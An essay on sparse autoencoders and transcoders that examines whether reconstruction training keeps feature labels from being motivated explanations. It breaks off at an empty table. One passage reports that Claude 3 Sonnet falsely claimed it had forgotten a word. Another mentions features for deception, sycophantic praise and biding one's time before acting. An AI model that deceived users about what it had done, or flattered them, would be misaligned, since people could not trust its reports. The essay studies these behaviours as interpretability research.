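# Do Features Learned by Reconstruction Escape Motivated Explanation?

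## How features are learned, how they get their labels, and what a motivated explanation is

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are small neural networks that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can interpret one at a time. These parts are called features. The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a network does by its internal steps. Each sparse autoencoder or transcoder is trained to reproduce the larger network's activity from a few features at a time. After training, people or other language models give each feature a label, which is a short description in words. Researchers disagree about how far the training is evidence that the labels are accurate.

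### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model represents each token as a list of numbers called an activation. The two main parts of a layer are the attention sublayer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which then processes each token separately. Both add their output to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers take as input.

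We often can't interpret a neuron, one of the numbers in an MLP's activation, by finding the texts that make it fire and seeing what they share, because those texts can be unrelated. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a small one-layer model in which a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* collects earlier examples, including a 2020 study of a small language model whose neurons each fired on an average of 3.6 recognisable patterns.

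One explanation is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A space of 512 dimensions can hold only 512 directions at right angles to each other, but it can hold far more that are nearly at right angles. A network can therefore store more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap a little. This overlap causes interference, where one active feature makes others look slightly active too. If each feature is rarely active, few are active at the same time, and the extra features are worth the interference. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were often active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When they were rarely active, it stored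 more than two by letting their directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real language models.

Bricken and colleagues give a small example of how training can produce a mixed neuron without superposition. A model has one on/off neuron and sees four equally common kinds of text, A to D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model must guess among three tokens the rest of the time, and its average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.7, so training favours the mixed neuron. Because of arguments like this one and failed experiments, the group stopped trying to build models with clean neurons and decomposed trained models instead.

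### What the training rewards

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the tool for taking them apart. It has one hidden layer, much wider than the activation it rebuilds. In Bricken and colleagues' version, for an activation **x**,

$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big)$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{b}_d$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2+\lambda\|\mathbf{f}\|_1$$

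with the loss averaged over all the activations in the training set. The top line is the encoder. In the run they studied most, **x** holds 512 numbers and **f** holds 4,096, one for each feature. Row *i* of the matrix $W_e$ is the direction that feature *i* reads. The bias $\mathbf{b}_e$ sets how strong a match must be, and the ReLU function turns every negative result into zero, which means the feature is off. The middle line is the decoder. Column *i* of $W_d$ is the direction that feature *i* writes, and the rebuilt activation $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the sum of those directions, each scaled by how active its feature is, plus a fixed offset $\mathbf{b}_d$. The full set of features is the dictionary.

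The loss has two terms. The first is the squared error between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sum of all the feature activations multiplied by λ, a penalty that leaves most features at zero on any given token. The columns of $W_d$ have a fixed length of one, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the feature activations and lengthening the columns to compensate. The penalty is needed because good reconstruction alone doesn't determine which dictionary the SAE learns. With eight times as many features as numbers to reconstruct, an SAE without the penalty could copy its input perfectly in endless ways, most of them meaningless.

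The penalty also has the side effect of shrinking the activations of the features that stay on, as Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) note in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) replaced the penalty with a hard limit, keeping only the *k* most active features on each token. For both methods, the usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of features active at once.

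A transcoder needs one change, a new target. An SAE reads an activation and rebuilds the same activation. A transcoder reads the input of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output:

$$\mathrm{TC}(\mathbf{x}) = W_d\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b}_e)+\mathbf{b}_d$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{TC} = \|\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x})-\mathrm{TC}(\mathbf{x})\|_2^2+\lambda\|\mathbf{f}\|_1$$

Here **f** is again the output of the ReLU. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) describes the training objective as the only difference between the two designs. Because of this difference, an SAE feature describes part of the model's representation at one point, while a transcoder feature describes a possible part of the computation from one point to the next.

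Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the idea to cross-layer transcoders, whose features read at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The prediction for layer $n$ then gathers contributions from every layer up to it:

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}_n = W_{1\to n}\,\mathbf{f}_1 + W_{2\to n}\,\mathbf{f}_2 + \dots + W_{n\to n}\,\mathbf{f}_n$$

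Each $\mathbf{f}_m$ holds the activations of the features that read at layer $m$, and the columns of $W_{m\to n}$ are the directions those features write at layer $n$. The loss sums the squared errors over all layers and again penalizes active features. Substituting these predictions for the model's MLP outputs gives a replacement model, which researchers can study in place of the original. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, had 30 million features.

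### From feature to label

A feature comes out of training with an index number, a direction it reads and a direction it writes, but no name. To find out what feature A/1/3450 responds to, one of the 4,096 in their main run, Bricken and colleagues ran text through the model and recorded where the feature was active and how strongly. Nearly all the strongest cases were in Arabic script, which Farsi and Urdu also use, so they called it an Arabic script feature.

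They then checked the label by counting tokens. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% when its activation is above 5. Even this good label doesn't fully describe when the feature fires. In five randomly drawn examples, the feature missed the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different feature fired there. When the tokenizer splits an Arabic character into two pieces, A/1/3450 typically fires only on the last.

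Nobody can work this way through the 16 million features that Gao and colleagues trained on activations from GPT-4, so a language model usually does the labelling. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes an open pipeline for this. The pipeline runs the SAE over 10 million tokens of text and stores every activation. For each feature, it picks 40 excerpts of 32 tokens in which the feature is active, and marks the active tokens with their activation strengths. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, reads the excerpts and writes a short description of what they have in common, which the pipeline stores under the feature's number. One feature was active on phrases such as "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat", and the model described it as prepositions and verbs of directional movement, often a return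 or reversal.

Labels made this way are cheap, at about $200 per million features, but checking them costs more. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), labelling 540 features with GPT-4.1 cost about $5. Scoring the labels, by testing how well a model can use them to predict activations, cost another $45.

A feature's label depends on which excerpts are shown. Paulo and colleagues found that showing only the excerpts where the feature fires most strongly tends to produce a precise label that fits those excerpts but not the rest of the feature's range. Sampling across the whole range can produce a label too broad to be informative. Some features have no excerpts to show. In one large dictionary for Gemma 2 9B, 15% of features never fired in the 10 million tokens.

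*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes a common variant in which the labelling model also sees texts where the feature is low, for contrast. Dunefsky and colleagues showed that a label can also come from the weights, without any excerpts. They compared the reading direction of a transcoder feature in GPT-2 small with the model's stored vector for every token in its vocabulary. The best matches were *oglu*, *owsky*, *zyk*, *chenko* and *kowski*, which a person still had to recognise as endings of European surnames, mostly Polish ones.

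Neither loss contains any words, only activations, weights, biases and a penalty for active features. Relabelling A/1/3450 "Hebrew script" would not change the reconstruction error. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) similarly describes features as unlabelled variables whose meaning people have to infer afterwards. Any constraint from reconstruction applies to the features, and it extends to a label only as far as the labeller sticks to the evidence about that feature. Natural language autoencoders are an exception, because they rebuild an activation from a written description of it, so their training does act on the words.

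### What makes an explanation motivated

The term "motivated explanation" comes from psychology. In *Motivated explanation*, Patterson, Operskalski and Barbey (2015) distinguish two kinds of goal people have when explaining something. People with an accuracy goal want the correct explanation, whatever it is, while people with a directional goal want a particular one, perhaps because it justifies them or shifts blame. They list three mental processes that generate explanations and six that evaluate them, such as weighing evidence and judging simplicity, and treat each as a process that a motive could influence. *Of Headlamps and Marbles*, an article on how people judge fairness, quotes a definition of a motive as "any wish, desire, or preference" about the outcome of reasoning.

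The psychological definition does not transfer directly, since a loss function has no wishes. For features and labels, a working definition is that an explanation is motivated when something other than evidence about the model's computation, such as readability, expectation or reward, drives its content or its acceptance. This is broader than the psychologists' usage. Patterson and colleagues allow that people may look first for confirming evidence without preferring any answer, and they see a directional motive only when there is a preference. Under the working definition, expectation counts in both cases. Motivation is also a matter of degree, because every short label involves some taste for simplicity. The test is whether the label would have been different, or been questioned more, without that taste.

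A motive can enter at four places: the training loss, the labeller, the choice of which features to report, and the choice of method.

A reader's judgement can influence which dictionary is kept, even though the training loss has no term for it, because someone has to set λ and choose between runs. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure of success, found none that satisfied them, and used several guides instead. The first on their list was manual inspection: "Do the features seem interpretable?" The sparsity penalty itself can be defended as a reasonable guess about the model's own features, which are sparse if the superposition hypothesis is right.

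The defence is harder to assess in particular cases. One of Bricken and colleagues' larger dictionaries has over a hundred features that mainly respond to the word "the" in different contexts. The penalty may have pushed too far towards sparsity and split a simpler structure into pieces, or the model may represent "the" in physics as its own unit because that allows sharper predictions than adding a general "the" to a general "physics". Bricken and colleagues thought the second explanation was likely to hold at least to some extent, but the loss cannot determine which is right.

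To label features, Bricken and colleagues gave Claude 2 up to 49 examples per feature, including weak and random ones, and asked for a succinct answer that named no specific tokens. These instructions are sensible if people will read the labels, but they push the labeller towards a tidy theme rather than a list of exceptions. Liu and Deng object to a deeper assumption, that every feature has a meaning that a theme like this can capture. Some features may mainly affect where the next layer's attention goes. A labeller that has to say what a set of excerpts shares will probably still name a topic for these features.

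Selective reporting can mislead even when every published label is true, because readers judge the whole dictionary by the examples they see. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, lists cherry-picked results among the field's problems, along with explanations that are artefacts of "human-imposed narratives". Bricken and colleagues state that they cherry-picked the features they examined in most detail, including the one for Arabic script, for ease of analysis. To offset this, one of them scored a random set of 162 features and neurons without knowing which were features and which were neurons.

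Researchers choose a method before any of this, and that choice is easy to overlook. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe a tendency to assume that a phenomenon is organised at whatever level the chosen method gave promising results. A team that trains an SAE gets features, and may then assume that the model computes with features. In their cautionary example from neuroscience, researchers could still tell what task an animal was doing from its prefrontal cortex after leaving out every neuron individually tuned to that task, so a study of single tuned neurons would have missed much of the organisation. Not every choice of method is motivated, though. Bricken and colleagues passed over more powerful dictionary-learning algorithms partly for the sake of accuracy, because those algorithms might recover features that the model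 itself cannot read.

### False labels and motivated labels

A motivated label can be true. Suppose a labeller expects to find a feature for Arabic, glances at a few excerpts of A/1/3450, and labels it "Arabic" without checking further. The label is largely right, even though the labeller chose it because they expected to find it.

An honest label can also be wrong. If a feature has several unrelated triggers, a careful labeller who sees only its strongest excerpts will name one trigger and miss the others. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a clearer example of error without motive. It takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in the fish's brain that predicted the photographs' emotional content, because it made many comparisons without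 correcting for their number. The paper reports a similar result for BERT, a language model, with its weights set at random so that it had learned nothing. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, some components of the model's activations still correlated with whether the review was positive, at the usual threshold for statistical significance. The model had no mechanism for sentiment, but an analyst with no stake in the result could mistake these correlations for evidence of one.

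An experimenter can test whether a label is true by checking it against new text and by intervening on the running model. To test whether the label is motivated, the experimenter instead has to keep the evidence the same, change what the labeller expects or is rewarded for, and see whether the label changes.

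## The view that reconstruction disciplines the explanation

Researchers who trust SAEs and transcoders argue that training settles most of what matters before anyone labels a feature, and that the labeller must then make predictions that can turn out wrong. They can accept that labellers have expectations. No single paper makes the whole argument. Its parts come mostly from people who built these methods, some of whom have also raised serious doubts about it.

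### Features come before their names

An older way to look for a concept inside a model is to train a probe, a classifier that detects the concept from the model's activations. To test whether a model represents sentiment, a researcher collects positive and negative texts, records the activations, and fits a direction that separates the two groups. Because the researcher chooses the concept, it may not match how the model divides things up. The probe may then fail for that reason alone, or succeed by detecting something that only correlates with the concept.

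*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes how this happened with Othello-GPT, a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. The first researchers to study it assumed that its features would be "black has a piece here" and "white has a piece here", and the network seemed not to store the board as directions. A second group found that it did, but in terms of the player about to move and the opponent. Because the players alternate, a direction that means "black" on one turn means "white" on the next. Templeton and colleagues point out that dictionary learning would not have started from the assumption about colour, though they don't show that it would have found the right answer.

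They give their own example from Claude 3 Sonnet, the Anthropic model they studied. They asked the model to forget a word, which it cannot do, and it claimed to have complied. One of the features active just before its answer responds to text about dilemmas and inner conflict. When they raised that feature to twice its maximum, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not forget. Nobody expected inner conflict to matter here, so nobody would have built a probe for it.

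Templeton and colleagues also compared the two methods in a few cases. They took the few examples that had led them to a feature and built a probe direction by subtracting the activations on the negative examples from those on the positive ones. They could not interpret any of these directions from the texts that activated them most, and most of the directions failed to steer the model as intended. But a few examples are very little data for a probe, and Templeton and colleagues say the result doesn't count against probes in general. The result is better evidence that features are easy to use than that they are free of bias.

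Peng and colleagues use the contrast to explain what they think SAEs are for. They start from two large evaluations in which SAEs performed poorly. One used 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and classifiers built on SAE features did no better than those built on the original activations. The other used 500 concepts, and simple methods beat SAEs both at detecting a concept and at steering a model towards it. Peng and colleagues find the detection results unsurprising, since a reconstruction holds less information than the activation it copies. They also point out that every task in these evaluations begins with a concept someone has already chosen.

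They argue that SAEs do better when the aim is to find out which concept matters. In one study they describe, researchers wanted to know what makes people click on news headlines. They trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, picked out the features that predicted clicks, and had a language model label those features. The researchers used the labels as hypotheses, and more of them proved statistically significant than with rival methods. A concept counts as "unknown" here if the researcher could not have said beforehand that it was the one that mattered, even if it is as familiar as surprise. Labellers can still find only concepts they have words for.

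Peng and colleagues add that a bad label does limited harm in this kind of work. Once the hypothesis is "headlines about protest get more clicks", anyone can mark which headlines are about protest and count the clicks, without using the SAE again. This is a good safeguard for claims about headlines but a weaker one for claims about a model, because the hypothesis could be true even if the feature that suggested it responds to something other than protest.

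The best example of a mistaken expectation about a model comes from Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a line of verse ending in "grab it", and it wrote a next line ending in "rabbit". They had expected the model to improvise, with features for rhyme and for meaning coming together at the last word. Instead, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began. Changing the features there changed the final word, while the same change at other positions had no effect. The team had fixed its labels and groupings before measuring the results of any intervention, so the results could not influence the labels.

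A finding that overturns the researchers' expectation is better evidence than one that confirms it. But this is still a selected case, and planning is a more exciting finding than improvisation. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in about half of the poems they looked at, and they say their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try.

Even when the features are fixed in advance, someone has to search a dictionary of millions of them, usually by choosing a few prompts, and then name the ones they find. The argument assumes that expectations kept out of training don't influence the search or the naming. Only tests that guard against the interpreter's expectations can show whether they do.

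### Leaving things out has a cost

A probe for sentiment pays no price for ignoring everything else in the activation. An SAE does, because whatever it leaves out adds to its reconstruction error. The loss function from the original design shows how much. Suppose an activation contains some content with strength *a*, in a direction that no other feature overlaps. If the dictionary has a feature for this content, with activation *f*, the content contributes

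$$(a-f)^2+\lambda f$$

to the loss. This is smallest at $f = a-\lambda/2$, as long as *a* is greater than λ/2. Without the feature, the contribution is $a^2$. Including the feature therefore saves $(a-\lambda/2)^2$ each time the content appears. If λ is 2, content of strength 5 saves 16, and content of strength 1 saves nothing.

This calculation does not take meaning into account, so a feature for flattery is learned in the same way as a feature for French place names. Templeton and colleagues, writing about their own company's product, reported features for slurs, sycophantic praise, deception and biding one's time before acting. They found these features unsurprising, given the model's training data.

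The strength and frequency of content still affect what a dictionary learns. Because the loss is averaged, representing content that appears once in a million tokens reduces it very little, and a dictionary of limited size will favour more common content. Templeton and colleagues found that rarer concepts needed larger dictionaries, and they thought that even their largest, with about 34 million features, might be orders of magnitude short of the full number of features. The rare content that a dictionary misses can be what a safety researcher is looking for.

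Reconstruction also lets researchers measure how much is missing. The usual measure is explained variance, which is 0 when the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 when it is perfect. All three of Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries reached at least 0.65. Bricken and colleagues measured the effect on the model's predictions. Replacing the MLP's activations with the reconstruction kept 79% of the MLP's benefit to those predictions, and a dictionary 32 times larger kept 94.5%. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) reports a less favorable result. Swapping reconstructions into one layer of a small model, Pythia-70M, raised its perplexity, roughly the number of tokens its prediction is split between, from 25 to 40.

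Lindsey and colleagues add an "error node" to their diagrams wherever the replacement model differs from the original. Nobody can interpret these nodes, but they show how much the explanation leaves out, and few other kinds of explanation include such a measure.

The argument holds only if good reconstruction finds the features the model uses, divided into the same units. A dictionary could capture most of the variance but miss a small component on which a decision depends, or capture all of the variance in pieces that the model never uses separately.

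### Matching the model at every layer

In an informal note, *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Chris Olah (2025), who worked on several of the Anthropic papers, distinguishes modelling what a network represents from modelling what it computes. This distinction makes the case easier for SAEs than for transcoders. With representation, Olah writes, "much can be forgiven". Features describe what an activation contains, and more than one description can be accurate, just as a street address and a pair of coordinates can both identify a house. If each feature has a single meaning and together they rebuild the activation, the reader learns what is in it. The reader has not been misled, even if the model's computation is hard to follow in those terms.

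This leniency covers only claims about content, such as "The activation contains the information that this text is Arabic." Good reconstruction of the activation doesn't establish that the model uses this feature to predict more Arabic, which is a claim about computation.

Transcoders make claims of the second kind from the start. Two mechanisms can give the same output, but only one of them can be the model's. Olah compares this with sorting. Selection sort finds the smallest item and swaps it to the front, so it turns 3, 2, 1 into 1, 2, 3 in a single swap. Bubble sort swaps neighbours, and passes through 2, 3, 1 and 2, 1, 3 on the way. Someone can tell which one ran by looking at the list after every swap, but not from the sorted list alone.

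Olah finds it reassuring that training a transcoder is more like the second situation. At each layer, the transcoder takes the model's real input and has to predict the real result, with only one nonlinear step in between. A set of transcoders could not, for example, do nothing for ten layers and then produce the answer in the eleventh, because the error at each of the first ten would be large. This leaves much less room for a mechanism that differs from the model's than matching only the final output would.

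The constraint is looser for the cross-layer transcoders of Ameisen and colleagues. Because one feature can write to many layers, the replacement can have the right state at every layer without each state depending on the one before. In either design, nothing checks what happens inside a single step, or on text unlike the training text. Olah argues that the layer-by-layer constraint limits the problem, and the same note goes on to build a toy example where a transcoder goes wrong within one layer. The constraint is reassuring only if one layer leaves little room to go wrong, so we need to find out whether a transcoder computes its output the way the model does.

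### Labels can fail

Even a labeller with strong expectations has to produce a description that other people can check. Paulo and colleagues treat a label as a classifier. They give a second language model the label and some new texts, and it should be able to predict which texts activate the feature. If the label sounds good but doesn't fit the feature, the predictions will be poor.

Templeton and colleagues worked through one label in this way by hand. They noticed a feature that fired on a misspelled variable, "rihgt", in Python code. It also fired on the same mistake in C and Scheme, which ruled out a feature for Python bugs alone. It didn't fire on "rihgt" in ordinary English, so "typos" was wrong too. Then they found that it fired on division by zero and on invalid inputs, where nothing was misspelled. They settled on "errors in code" and added that the feature probably doesn't cover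 every kind of error.

Automated tests of this sort supplied much of the early evidence for SAEs. In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 label each feature from five strongly activating fragments of text. GPT-3.5 then used the label to predict the feature's activation, token by token, on ten other fragments, half of them strongly activating and half random. The score was the correlation between predicted and real activations. Among the labels for the first five features in one dictionary, "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, while "actions performed by a subject or object" sounded reasonable but scored −0.11, which made it useless for predicting the feature's activation.

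On average, SAE features scored well above random directions, the individual numbers of the residual stream, and the directions found by principal component analysis and independent component analysis. The advantage shrank in later layers and had almost disappeared by the last one. Cunningham and colleagues suggested that SAEs may work less well there, or that late features are better described by their effect on the output, which GPT-4 was not shown.

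In the same year, Bricken and colleagues compared features with neurons. In their blind scoring, which covered the full range of activation strengths, the median neuron scored 0, meaning that the scorer could not form a hypothesis about it. The median feature scored 12, and they considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. In a harder test, Claude used its own labels to judge which tokens each feature or neuron makes more likely to come next. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%. Neither the SAE's training nor the labeller had used information about these effects, so there was no particular reason to expect a label invented to suit the excerpts to predict them.

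These comparisons established that short descriptions fit SAE features much better than they fit neurons. This result is about how easy the units are to describe, and neurons did badly even though they certainly belong to the model. A high score also doesn't rule out a convenient label that picks out the same texts as the true one. A passing score can count in a label's favour only after researchers show that label scores separate true labels from convenient ones, and random baselines are one way to test this.

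## The view that labels are stories, and the view that each label must be tested

A short description can fit a feature well and still be wrong about the model. Sceptics about SAEs and transcoders suspect that this happens often. They think a label is a story that a reader tells about a set of excerpts, and that good reconstruction is little evidence for the story. Other researchers think a label should not be accepted until it passes a test suited to the claim it expresses.

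### Structure that belongs to the data

Photographs of trees resemble one another, so they may produce similar activations even in a network that doesn't use the concept of a tree. An SAE can learn a feature for those similar activations, and a labeller will correctly report that the feature fires on photographs of trees, but this doesn't show that the network uses the concept.

Critics of SAEs illustrate the point with a thought experiment about a model that draws animals. Its early layers work out what the user wants and turn it into fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and tail length. The later layers draw from those numbers alone, so nothing in them corresponds to "giraffe". If someone trained an SAE on the later layers while users asked for many kinds of animal, describing a giraffe in the model's own variables could take fifty active features, whereas a "giraffe" feature would do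 it with one. The sparsity penalty would therefore favour features such as "giraffe" and "elephant", and a reader of the labels would think that the model works from a catalogue of animals. But if someone set the fifty numbers by hand to suit a unicorn, the model would draw a unicorn even if it had never seen one, which a catalogue can't explain.

Transcoders face the same difficulty. Suppose all the inputs to a layer lie on a complicated curve in a plane, and the layer rotates the plane. The rotation does not depend on the curve, but a transcoder could still learn a feature for each stretch of the curve, use it to output the rotated stretch, and make very little error.

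One reply is that the animal drawer does only one thing, while a language model can do a huge number of things, though only a few at a time, and a single dictionary has to cover them all. The dictionary may be too small to represent a thousand kinds of animal separately, in which case training will make it represent the fifty shared variables instead. This reply is plausible, but it depends on the dictionary being too small, so it gets weaker as dictionaries grow.

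Supporters also point out that predicting text rewards a model for picking up regularities in text, so most patterns in its activations should be ones it has learned to use. That probably holds for common patterns. But text contains far more regularities than any finite model can exploit, and the activations alone don't show which ones the model uses.

Some supporters think the distinction matters less than critics suppose. If an activation contains the information that there is a red square, the label "red square" conveys something true, whether the model handles colour and shape together or separately. Critics answer that the raw activation contains the same information without reconstruction error. Supporters can correctly reply that people can read the labels and can't read the raw numbers, but this doesn't show that the labels are faithful.

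A network with random weights also allows a direct check, because any pattern in its activations must come from the data or the architecture. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports that labels for such networks can score about as well as labels for trained ones.

An SAE can miss structure in the data as well as add structure that isn't there. Kempner Institute's *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* explains that each encoder design limits which patterns of feature activation the SAE can produce, and that the SAE succeeds only to the extent that the concepts in the data fit those limits. Choosing a design therefore involves a guess about how those concepts are structured.

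### The strong feature hypothesis

Labelling every feature makes most sense if features are what a model is made of. The intuition behind this idea is that directions are the units that carry meaning. Olah, in *What is a Linear Representation?*, traces it to early work on word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives "queen".

In the essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team separates two versions of this idea and accepts that there is good evidence for the weak one, which is that networks represent many things as directions. The strong version is that everything a network does consists of operations on such directions. If that is true, and each direction has a single meaning that a person can understand in isolation, a large enough catalogue of labelled features would describe the model completely.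 Some safety proposals depend on this because they involve listing all of a model's features and checking whether each is safe.

The essay gives several reasons for doubt. "Dog" could equally be a simple concept or a compound of the breeds, and a model may not divide things up at the level a labeller finds natural. Other units may have a clear function but no meaning that excerpts could reveal. If a model contains something like the counter a programmer uses to track how many times a loop has run, a labeller will struggle to identify it from excerpts, because it may correspond to nothing in the text.

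A feature's role can also vary with context. While studying how small models handle relative clauses, the essay's author found features that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural. In the excerpts where they were most active, many of these features appeared to do something more specific. A label based on those excerpts would have missed their role in handling relative clauses.

The most far-reaching objection comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can know something without storing it as a separate item. A chess program may choose one move over another because it searched 200 moves ahead and the chosen move came out better on average. It stores its choice in a variable, but perhaps not its reasons, which are spread across the search. Many animals behave as if they were trying to spread their genes, but nothing inside them represents that goal. If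 a language model had goals of this kind, even a complete list of its features would not include them.

Even a correct label may only postpone the explanation it seems to give. If a network recognises Arabic using an Arabic feature, we still need to know how the feature recognises Arabic, and a feature that matches letters is very different from one that also responds to grammar. In a later review of the essay, the author judged that this regress was probably always fatal to any version of the hypothesis that gives each feature one meaning.

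In the discussion of *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, readers asked what experiment could show whether the hypothesis is false or is true but involves features people can't understand. The author suggested looking for a structure that clearly serves a function but doesn't fit the model of features as single directions. Earlier work had already found features that need more than one dimension. Defenders can widen the definition of a feature to include them, but the hypothesis predicts less each time they do.

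The author's review adds that "is wrong" would have been a better title, and that far fewer researchers now treat SAE features as the model's true variables. It also describes SAEs as useful for exploration and debugging. This is consistent with the critique, which undermines the claim that a catalogue of features could be complete. A single label, such as "Arabic script", can still describe its feature correctly.

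### Where the meaning comes from

Because the training loss has no term for meaning, sceptics see every label as something a reader adds. *DECODE* (2026), a study of failures in automated labelling, notes that labelling models are prone to unfaithful explanations. In one of its examples, mathematical terms are split across two features with no discernible principle. Each feature looks coherent by itself, so a labeller could give it a sensible mathematical label. Testing the labels one at a time would not reveal that the boundary between the features is arbitrary.

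Labels based only on the texts that activate a feature also do not by themselves show how the feature affects the model's behaviour, as *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) points out. The label "coffee" may describe when a feature fires but not what it causes.

*Interpreto* (2025), which presents a software library for explaining language models, warns that labels can also change a great deal with the wording of the prompt. It adds that when a concept is hard to interpret, the problem may be the model, the set of concepts or the interpretation, and that researchers lack ways to tell which. This allows a double standard, since researchers can credit the dictionary when a labeller succeeds without blaming anything in particular when it fails.

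Supporters can reply that the same gap in the loss keeps the labeller's expectations from influencing the features during training. Those expectations can still influence the labels.

### Readability as a selection pressure

Researchers can still let their expectations influence the features when they choose which training runs to keep. Sceptics add that researchers may keep a method because its features are easy to read. Bricken and colleagues, for instance, summarised their achievement as extracting a large number of interpretable features.

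*Methodological disaster zone*, a song about interpretability posted in June 2026 with detailed annotations, makes this argument at length. The songwriter helped create AxBench, a benchmark on which simple methods outperformed SAEs. According to the annotations, researchers describe SAE training as unsupervised, but they begin with intuitions about what they should find. If they don't find it, they adjust the set-up and train again. The songwriter calls this "an informal sort of supervised learning".

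The songwriter thinks objective measures such as reconstruction error generally matter less in practice than how interpretable the features seem. No SAE scores perfectly on these measures, and even a perfect score wouldn't show which of several equally good dictionaries is right. Demanding more sparsity tends to make the features easier to read but the SAE less trustworthy. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) offers some independent support for this last point, concluding that most SAEs in use are too sparse to learn the correct features.

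The same pressure may act on a whole field. According to the annotations, researchers converged on SAEs in 2024 after the Golden Gate Claude demonstration, in which Anthropic amplified features related to the Golden Gate Bridge until the model mentioned it in every answer. The demonstration was vivid, but the original work had not compared the method with strong alternatives such as prompting the model. SAE researchers have also made fun of their own habits. An April Fools' post, *a selection of randomly selected sae features*, promises to show that uninterpretable features often become interpretable after some "tweaking of dashboards", the displays people use to inspect them.

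These observations come from people in the field, one of whom works on a rival family of methods, so they don't measure how strong the pressure is. The pressure also has limits, because someone who chooses between training runs controls a few settings, such as dictionary size and the sparsity penalty, and can't dictate what each of a million features responds to. The same doubts apply not only to SAEs but also to methods that search for a concept by intervening on the model, as the song's second verse points out. Searching in many places can produce chance findings, as in the dead salmon study, and powerful versions of these methods can find structure even in random networks.

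Some researchers defend judging by eye. Olah and Adam Jermyn, in an argument discussed in the annotations, say that a field still working out its goals needs room to explore without fixed metrics, because benchmarks can encourage small improvements to old ideas. The songwriter has some sympathy with this, but replies that without benchmarks researchers follow fashion, and well-known groups get attention whatever they do.

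### A label as a hypothesis

On the conditional view, it doesn't matter much that a label began as a guess or a hope, since hypotheses in any science can begin that way, but the label must then be tested. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, set three requirements for an interpretability claim. A targeted test must be able to prove the claim wrong, the finding must hold up across runs and on new kinds of input, and the claim must predict behaviour nobody has yet observed.

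They use an imagined neuron in a translation model to show why the second requirement matters. Given "The doctor lost a stethoscope", the model has to choose a gender in Spanish, and it writes *El doctor*. One neuron controls the choice of the masculine form. In the toy training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, so the labels "doctor" and "male" fit the neuron equally well. If "doctor" is right, the model is inferring gender from a profession, which may be a harmful bias. If "male" is right, the neuron only expresses a gender that the model already has. An auditor looking for bias could choose "doctor" and the model's developer could choose "male", and both labels would fit the data perfectly, however much of it they had. To find out which is right, someone has to test the neuron on women who are doctors and men who aren't.

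Lamsiyah and colleagues add that different claims need different tests. Their survey separates four:

- Recoverability is whether the method finds the structure it was looking for, where someone can specify that structure.
- Semantic interpretability is whether a description makes predictions about a feature's activations or effects that rival descriptions don't.
- Mechanistic faithfulness is whether an explanation identifies computations that the original model uses.
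- Behavioural utility is success on a stated task.

A feature can satisfy one of these and fail another. The survey also grades the evidence for particular claims about features, with separate rows for two kinds of usefulness, prediction and control:

| Claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
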